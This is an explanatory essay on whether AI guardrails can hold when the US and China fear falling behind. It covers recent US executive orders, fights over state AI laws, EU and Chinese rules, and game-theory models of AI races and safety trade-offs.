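# Can legal and ethical guardrails constrain AI development when governments fear falling behind?

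## What are AI guardrails, and why might a race weaken them?

An AI guardrail is a limit that a government, company or profession sets to keep the development or use of artificial intelligence within acceptable bounds without stopping it. A law that makes a company test its model before release is a guardrail, and so is a company's own promise not to sell its software for mass surveillance. A halt to all AI research would not be a guardrail. Most governments that worry about AI favour guardrails in some form. They also worry that limits at home will let a rival take the lead, and the United States and China worry about each other most.

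Politicians often worry about both AI's safety and falling behind in its development. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Asked about this the next day, President Donald Trump told reporters, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," then added that "whoever wins with AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures," according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), so long as the country did not lose its edge over China, though neither he nor Trump described any rule.

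### Legal, ethical and technical guardrails

A legal guardrail is a limit that a legislature or regulator sets and backs with a penalty, a ban or liability for damage. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Chee, Koh and Lee (2026), in *Global tug of war over AI rules*, list its enforcers as the European Commission's AI Office, the European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities in the member states. China has instead written separate regulations for recommendation algorithms, synthetically generated content and generative AI. The generative AI regulation was still a draft when the Carnegie Endowment (2023) described them. All three require developers to file information with a state registry of algorithms and pass a security self-assessment.

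Developers and professions set ethical guardrails for themselves, such as statements of principles, policies on what customers may do with a model, and public pledges. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, dates the spread of such documents to about 2016, when Western technology companies began to write them. A recent example is the voluntary accord that the leaders of six large American technology companies signed in the autumn of 2026, which Trump announced while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Courts generally do not enforce such pledges, so the pressure to keep them comes from a company's concern for its reputation or from staff who would resign over a breach.

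A government can help create a guardrail without making it legally binding. UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, but nobody can be fined under it. If companies may ignore a testing scheme that a ministry designs, the scheme works in practice much like a pledge.

Engineers use "guardrail" more narrowly, to mean a safeguard built into the product, such as a filter that blocks a request for a bomb recipe or training that makes a model refuse it. The political dispute is over whether anyone can require developers to install these technical guardrails, which depends on law and promises.

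### Rules on building AI and rules on using it

Guardrails also differ in what they restrain. Some cover use, meaning what people do with a finished system, such as screening job applicants or breaking into computers, while others cover development, meaning how a company trains, tests and releases the system. The EU's Act covers both. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, treats the two differently. On use, it directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who breaks into a computer with the help of AI. On development, it offers companies a voluntary review of their most capable models, and a clause rules out reading the order as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

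Rules on AI development are harder to write than rules on its use, partly because of a double bind that Chesterman takes from David Collingridge, who described it half a century ago. Early in the life of a technology, control is easy, but too little is known about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. A training run, unlike a computer break-in, has no specific victim or date. Existing law also covers much of AI use (a bank that turns down borrowers because of their race breaks the law with or without an algorithm), and in Chesterman's view "most laws can govern most AI use cases most of the time." Lawmakers have much less existing law to draw on for development. They must first decide which models a rule covers. The obvious target is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but which models qualify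 changes every few months. The June order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, who is to set the threshold using classified tests of hacking ability.

Enforcement is harder too. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant models in Stanford's AI index for 2022. By the time Chesterman wrote, about 70 per cent of people with a new doctorate in AI were going into industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades earlier. So the people best able to judge whether a training run is dangerous tend to work for the company running it. A government can police how people use AI on its own territory, wherever the model came from, but a developer that dislikes a training rule may train in another country. Chesterman found that no major jurisdiction had banned research on general AI,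 and he thought one likely reason was fear of pushing it elsewhere. Computer chips are a partial exception, since inspectors can find and count them. The most prominent use of chips to control AI development so far is the American export controls on advanced chips, which restrain developers in China.

A race puts most of its pressure on rules about development. The lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and every month a company spends on compulsory testing appears to shorten it by a month. Rules on use, such as those for prosecuting hackers, do not delay developers. Governments that feel they are in a race are therefore likely to accept rules on use and resist rules on development, and there are signs of this on both sides of the Pacific. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told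 a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, says Gao wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy and not to hold the technology back. One exception is China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI, which required developers to use training data that was "true and accurate," a standard so strict that the Carnegie Endowment doubted chatbots could meet it.

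### What people mean by an AI arms race

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies judge their progress by whether they are ahead of a rival. The phrase "AI arms race" began with a narrower meaning. Prominent AI and robotics researchers used it in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. In 2017 Vladimir Putin declared that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world," and China set a goal of leading by 2030. Soon afterwards, more than a dozen governments had national AI initiatives, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). By then people were using the phrase for at least three kinds of contest, in weapons, commerce and technological leadership generally.

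Scholars of war define an arms race fairly strictly. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable and closely entangled nations at the same time, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, while growth in an arms race was above 10 per cent and sometimes reached 20 or 25. The defence analyst Paul Scharre applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found that AI did not meet it. American military research on AI came to about $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Those figures are dated, but in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition."

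Scharre calls military rivalry in AI a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and he fears that armed forces in a hurry will skimp on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. That pressure came from a timetable and a funding deadline, but with AI it can come from a rival. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has told the armed forces that going too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," meaning an imperfect fit between what a system does and what people want from it.

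AI companies are also racing each other for customers. The think tank CEPA points out that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of how they are doing. A company that delays a release for safety testing may lose sales to an American competitor as easily as to a Chinese one, so this race would continue even if the United States and China were on good terms.

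When presidents talk about an AI race, they usually mean a race for general technological leadership. Washington's AI Action Plan of 2025 said the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, whose winner would set world standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. History gives this some support. Scharre likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and notes that between 1830 and 1890 the early industrialisers Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per head while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. But those gains came from using the new machines across a whole economy over decades, not from building the best machine a few months early. A more dramatic version of the race concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington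 an AI race*, many in American policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first. If so, a lead of a few months could be decisive. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) replies that the contest has no finish line, because rivals copy each advance so quickly.

Political arguments mix up the three contests, so people oppose limits on one for reasons that apply to another. Privacy and monopoly rules are ordinary commercial law, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has traced how lobbyists carried the same reasoning into national-security arguments against breaking up large technology companies. Belief in a race can do damage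 even if it is mistaken. Thilo Hagendorff argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that a race makes technical precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start once the belief in a race becomes widespread.

### The actors and the argument

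Most frontier AI development happens in the United States. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a president opposed to slowing it and a Congress too divided to legislate. China is the main challenger and already has an extensive system of AI rules, filing and assessment, according to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026). The European Union has the most comprehensive statute, though Axios reported that its Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay parts of its AI rules. The United Kingdom has no general AI law, but it hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and runs a state institute that tests frontier models. The leading developers are private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace.

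A common argument about these actors combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that fear of falling behind discourages governments from restricting AI, that guardrails therefore cannot constrain AI development alone, and that social scientists in development teams can partly make up for this.

To judge whether fear of falling behind weakens guardrails, we need to know which rules governments dropped, delayed or passed, and why. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win. But politicians who invoke China may have other motives, such as a general dislike of regulation or a wish to keep investment from going to any other country, even a friendly one. Fear of falling behind also does not prove that guardrails cannot suffice. A government that believes it is in a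 race may still regulate firmly, and guardrails might fall short even without rivals, for the reasons Collingridge gave. The case for involving social scientists, researchers trained to study people and institutions, depends on whether their presence changes what a company builds, which it could do even if no government feared falling behind.

The history of Trump's June order connects the three. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about the cybersecurity risks of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. The White House then drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily let the government examine such models before release. On 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, Trump called it off. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want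 anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and hand China the lead. He raised this objection even though Chinese developers themselves face state filing and security assessments.

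Twelve days later Trump signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as nearly identical. The signed order cut the period for government access from 90 days to at most 30. Fear of China appears to have delayed a mild measure and perhaps weakened it, but did not stop it. The delay may have had another cause, since one source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation."

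The provisions that survived leave much uncovered. Developers can decline to take part, the tests cover only hacking ability, and officials get access in the last month before a model goes to outside partners. By then the company has largely decided what the model is for and which harms to look for. A social scientist on the development team could have raised those matters earlier, for instance by finding out how a rural hospital with no security staff would cope once a model made flaws in the hospital's software easy to find. The company would still have to decide whether to act on the answer with a competitor's release a few weeks away, and the order doesn't address that decision.

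## Why would a government that fears AI still decline to restrict it?

A government can believe that AI is dangerous, want every country to restrict it, and still refuse to go first. The disadvantages of restriction begin immediately, while the safety gained depends partly on what a rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can lay out this reasoning step by step. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on the beliefs about AI it starts from.

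### Two governments, three payoff tables

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrict AI development or race, without knowing what the other will decide. Each scores the possible results by how good they are for itself, counting both the benefits of leading and its share of the harm from any disaster. The numbers below are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

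| What this government gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It restricts, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival restricts | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | −5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 4 if the rival restricts AI, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by restricting AI. A government with these payoffs thinks a shared race is worse than shared restraint, but it also thinks being the only one ahead is worth the added danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that assumption, any pause makes a state less secure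 if the rival keeps going.

The stag hunt changes only the value of racing alone, which is now 3, less than the 4 from joint restraint. A government would therefore hold back if it were sure its rival would too, and would race only out of distrust. Let p be the probability that the rival restricts. Restricting is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restricting is better when p is above two-thirds. At 70 per cent, restricting is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, while at 60 per cent, restricting is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. These values reflect the belief that a reckless AI project could ruin the country that runs it, so even an uncontested win is worth less than safety.

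In a game of chicken, the government believes that two hurried projects at once would end in something worse than defeat. Racing alone is again worth 5, but a shared race is worth −5. Restricting is still worth 4p, while racing is worth 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, so restricting is better unless the rival is more than five-sixths likely to restrict. If the government is convinced that the rival will race, it should restrict, whereas in a stag hunt it should race.

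Much of the recent literature is about which payoff table fits the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, gives a test for this. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, the gain is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1, and in a coordination game much like the stag hunt if c is 3. Chicken cannot arise in this model, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated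 does not reduce its loss by holding back.

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whether a government gains by building AI while its rival pauses depends on the probability of doom. If a pause by both sides leaves things as they are, building alone makes sense only when the chance of winning times its value exceeds the chance of doom times its harm. For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the two sides balance at a 10 per cent chance of doom. Above that, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does better to pause if the other does. A commenter objected that a leader who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing might put a far higher value on winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for wanting the United States to race is also a reason not to. People who favour racing usually assume that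 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, the race also raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and that the real problem is trust.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that distrust can keep states racing even when they expect a catastrophe to do far more harm than winning would do good. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, the paper's formulas make it rational to match a rival's pause once the harm of a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. Pausing while the rival races becomes rational only above about 8.9 times. Between those thresholds, both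 states would prefer a joint pause, but neither can safely start one. When one state is well ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses for safety and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

### How much safety a racer gives up

Governments and developers more often decide how much care to take than whether to race or restrict AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision in a way that many later models build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

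A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the amount trimmed divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team also runs the extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so safety falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams (n) rises.

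If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader only needs to be just fast enough to discourage the runner-up. If the gap between them is Δ, the runner-up must accept a safety level of s − Δ to overtake, which is also the value it can expect from winning. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead and a hated rival takes almost no precautions. The table gives the results for each case, where k is en − e + 1 and x is the winner's capability.

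| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k, otherwise k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) | 1/3 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) | 5/12 |

The last column shows the model's best-known result, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In this example, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, take full precautions. Once they can compare capabilities, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions, and five races out of twelve end in disaster. With five teams instead of two, the risk of disaster when teams know nothing rises from zero to 60 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the risk falls from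 33 to 19 per cent when they know only their own capability and from 42 to 23 per cent when they know both. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, a race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found a larger exception by adding luck to the race, so that the better-placed state usually wins but not always. States that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to race, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, open information is safer than secrecy. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the American government pursued partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said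 he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

Openness looks even better if the racers can react to each other over time. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good, under a danger that destroys both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither goes beyond a definite point, because whoever stops there can count on the other to follow. If each finds out slowly enough that the other has stopped, racing forever becomes self-sustaining and disaster is certain.

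Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would change alone) leads to disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. Better monitoring can even do harm at this level of trust, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other. They say the model may also fit the United States and China.

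### When regulation helps and when it harms

A race justifies regulation only under some conditions, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out in *To regulate or not*. Developers in their model complete a number of rounds and earn a small benefit in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers take precautions that reduce their gains, and they advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and advance at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing well.

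When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything else. If every developer is safe, each earns half the prize at normal speed. If every developer is unsafe, each earns that half s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for the group when (1 − p)s is less than 1, or p is greater than 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3s), because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize.

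Suppose cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety anyway, so a safety rule changes little. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they cut corners even though all would be better off if none did, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, the speed is worth the risk, and a rule that enforces safety leaves the group worse off. With more competitors, regulation helps over a wider range of risk.

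If the finish is far away, the conflict is reversed. Developers lean towards safety because the steady income from each round matters more than the prize, and when the risk is low they can be more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should then encourage risk-taking, for instance with lighter monitoring.

That conclusion deserves some suspicion, because their measure of welfare is the average payoff of the developers. They also tested a version in which competitors share the damage, but the measure still leaves out harm to the public. A race that looks like healthy innovation by this measure could still be one a government ought to restrain.

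A rule's effect also depends on how many competing laboratories it binds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why a laboratory goes too fast: it wants to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative case, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each uses for research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost. National law faces this problem because a government can impose a common rule on its own laboratories but not on foreign ones.

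### What happens when people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 172 pairs of people recruited online play a simple race game. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafely could lose everything, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

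The researchers had expected people to behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and a person's general taste for risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held, but the opponent's last move did predict unsafe moves. If two players were level and a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.

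The finding in the paper's title is shakier. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often, but the statistical evidence was weak and passed the usual threshold only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. They also never ran the game without a rival, so they could not measure how much risk competition added. And since two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones, some of the recklessness was a response to the pay. The experiment supports the idea that racers copy each other's carelessness, at least among strangers playing for small sums. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game used more extreme and less varied strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human decision-makers.

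### Competition for firms and capital

A government may also decline to regulate AI because companies, money and skilled people can leave. When governments loosen rules to attract or keep them, it is called regulatory competition, and it can happen even between close allies. A government can compete this way without believing that AI is dangerous or that leadership in AI decides wars.

The incentive not to restrict AI is strongest for small countries. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's population is considering a safety rule that would prevent harm worth 100 to the world. The country's share of that benefit is about 1. If the rule drives away an investment worth 3, the country loses by adopting it, even though the world gains. If the company behind the investment then carries on as before across the border, the country has given up the investment and prevented no harm.

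In the Just Security essay, Chesterman calls it rational for smaller jurisdictions to offer only gentle guidance, since they will end up following rules that larger ones write. The tragedy in his title is that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa. He considers the EU and China large enough, or single-minded enough, to impose tough controls.

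A large market makes it harder for companies to escape regulation by moving. A company that moves its offices out of Europe still wants European customers, so rules on everything sold in Europe still apply to it. Lawmakers can apply rules on AI training to such companies too, by making compliance a condition of sale. An agreement between the United States and China would not end regulatory competition, because France and Britain would still be competing for the same data centres.

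### Lobbying that invokes a rival

Companies that would bear the cost of a rule have a reason to bring up foreign rivals whether or not the threat is real. People can answer a complaint about profits by saying that public safety matters more, but a warning that the rule will help China gives officials a public reason to do what the company wants. Officials also can't easily check the claim, because the companies hold much of the evidence about who is ahead.

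In a stag hunt, such lobbying only has to slightly lower a government's estimate of how likely its rival is to show restraint. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent will restrict AI. If a lobbyist persuades it that the chance is 60 per cent, it will race, even though its view of AI's dangers has not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lobbying is unnecessary because the government would race anyway. In a game of chicken, it backfires because a government that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back. People who invoke China are therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that a race between two reckless powers would be survivable.

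The appeal to competition often leaves out the option of joint restraint. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China," in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The objection is fair if one country stops alone, but much weaker against a ban that also binds Alibaba.

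Sacks's telephone call to Trump, whatever its effect, is the clearest recent case of the appeal reaching a decision-maker. Companies can also support rules out of self-interest. Chesterman suspects that large companies ask for regulation partly because friendly rules would raise costs for smaller competitors, and critics suspected the same when the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace in September. A company's motive does not determine whether its claim is true, but it gives a government good reason to have its own estimate of the rival's capabilities and intentions.

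### Where the models are weakest

Most of these models treat a state as one person with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and point to contests inside each country, such as the American presidential election every four years. A president may expect to take the blame if China pulls ahead before the next vote, while a disaster ten years later would fall to someone else. The country could then be in a stag hunt while its president faces a prisoner's dilemma. The opposite can also happen if an official fears a scandal at home more than a foreign lead.

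The payoffs themselves are guesses, so these models can show which beliefs lead to a race but not which beliefs are correct. The 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues use is their own reading of surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone are nearer 5 per cent. At a 15 per cent risk, a state should match its rival's pause if it rates catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At 5 per cent, the same formulas put that threshold at about 2.9, so a government that rates catastrophe as twice as bad would join a mutual pause under the first estimate and refuse under the second. Gan likewise takes the 75 per cent figure from another group's scenario and presents it as an illustration. In Gan's model, the contest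 for the prize explains 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent.

Many of the models also end when somebody wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI settles everything. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country reaches AGI, but note that the result could change if the second country benefits from copying the first, as Arbel and Tokson believe AI rivals do. The case for racing is weaker if coming first is worth less, and weaker still if the loser goes on to build its own system, because that system could be dangerous even if the winner's is safe.

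A race can persist even without a finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that compete indefinitely for profits while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the leading firm's capability pulls further ahead of safety research. The only equilibrium is to race when the danger is low and to pace when it is high, with either possible in the middle range. Pacing means that the leader slows down until safety catches up. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but never rules out a race. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices.

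The model's most important simplification for guardrails is that it offers only an all-or-nothing choice. A government that requires a few weeks of testing gives up far less than one that halts development. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating was worth 2 because a careful country had only a 25 per cent chance of coming first. If a modest rule leaves it a 48 per cent chance, dropping the rule is worth only (0.5 − 0.48) × 8, or 0.16. The rule makes sense against an equally careful rival if the safety it adds is worth more than 0.16. The same fear of China could therefore justify refusing a halt but not refusing a test.

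## Has the fear of falling behind stopped governments from regulating?

Fear of a rival has delayed some AI rules since January 2025 and weakened others, but it has not stopped governments from regulating. The American federal government has come closest to having no rules on AI development, yet it made a company withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act and kept the rest. China has continued to add rules, while Britain has not yet passed a law its government promised in 2024.

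Governments' motives are harder to establish, because politicians seldom have just one reason for a decision and China is a convenient one to give. It helps to ask whether a rule would have slowed frontier development at all, since a rule that would not have done so could hardly make a country lose its lead. It also helps to look for decisions that changed while the rivalry stayed the same, because something other than the rivalry must have caused those changes.

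### Washington's repeals and its fight with the states

President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed many of Biden's guardrails within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told officials to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance." The text never mentions China. Its stated aims are to keep a lead the country already had and to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas." Dislike of Biden's policies, without any fear of a foreign rival, could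 also explain the order.

China became an explicit argument a few months later, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state and local laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Senator Ted Cruz that he could hardly imagine how to comply with "50 different sets of regulation." Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the proposal was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and that two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it.

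On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Most Republican governors had opposed it in a letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Parents whose children had died after harm online also campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, told the Senate that states had protected people while Congress had not. The country music industry in her state had won a law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

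The moratorium had a better chance of passing than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cruz had offered a version that would last five years and spare some laws on children and performers, and he said it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Once she did, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Still, the China argument had failed in a Senate that Trump's party controlled. Both sides also claimed to be helping the country lead. Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium," while Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment to remove it with Blackburn, said passing the amendment would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

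The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 then advised against sending AI-related federal funds to states with "burdensome AI regulations," as IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025) reports. The same passage warned against interfering with states' rights to pass prudent laws, which the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025) also mentions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists some safety measures among the plan's priorities, including model evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity, but says the plan applies mainly to the government and not to companies.

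In December 2025 Trump went further, with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This order describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump attacked state laws indirectly:

- The Attorney General was to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
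- The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or promised not to enforce it.

Officials were also to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

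The race explains this order only in part. The only state law the order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. That law covers decisions such as whom to hire or lend to, and would do little to slow the training of a frontier model. The Justice Department nevertheless joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against it, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Hostility to anti-discrimination rules explains the choice of Colorado better than fear of China does. Companies might also complain about 50 sets of rules even if their country had no rivals.

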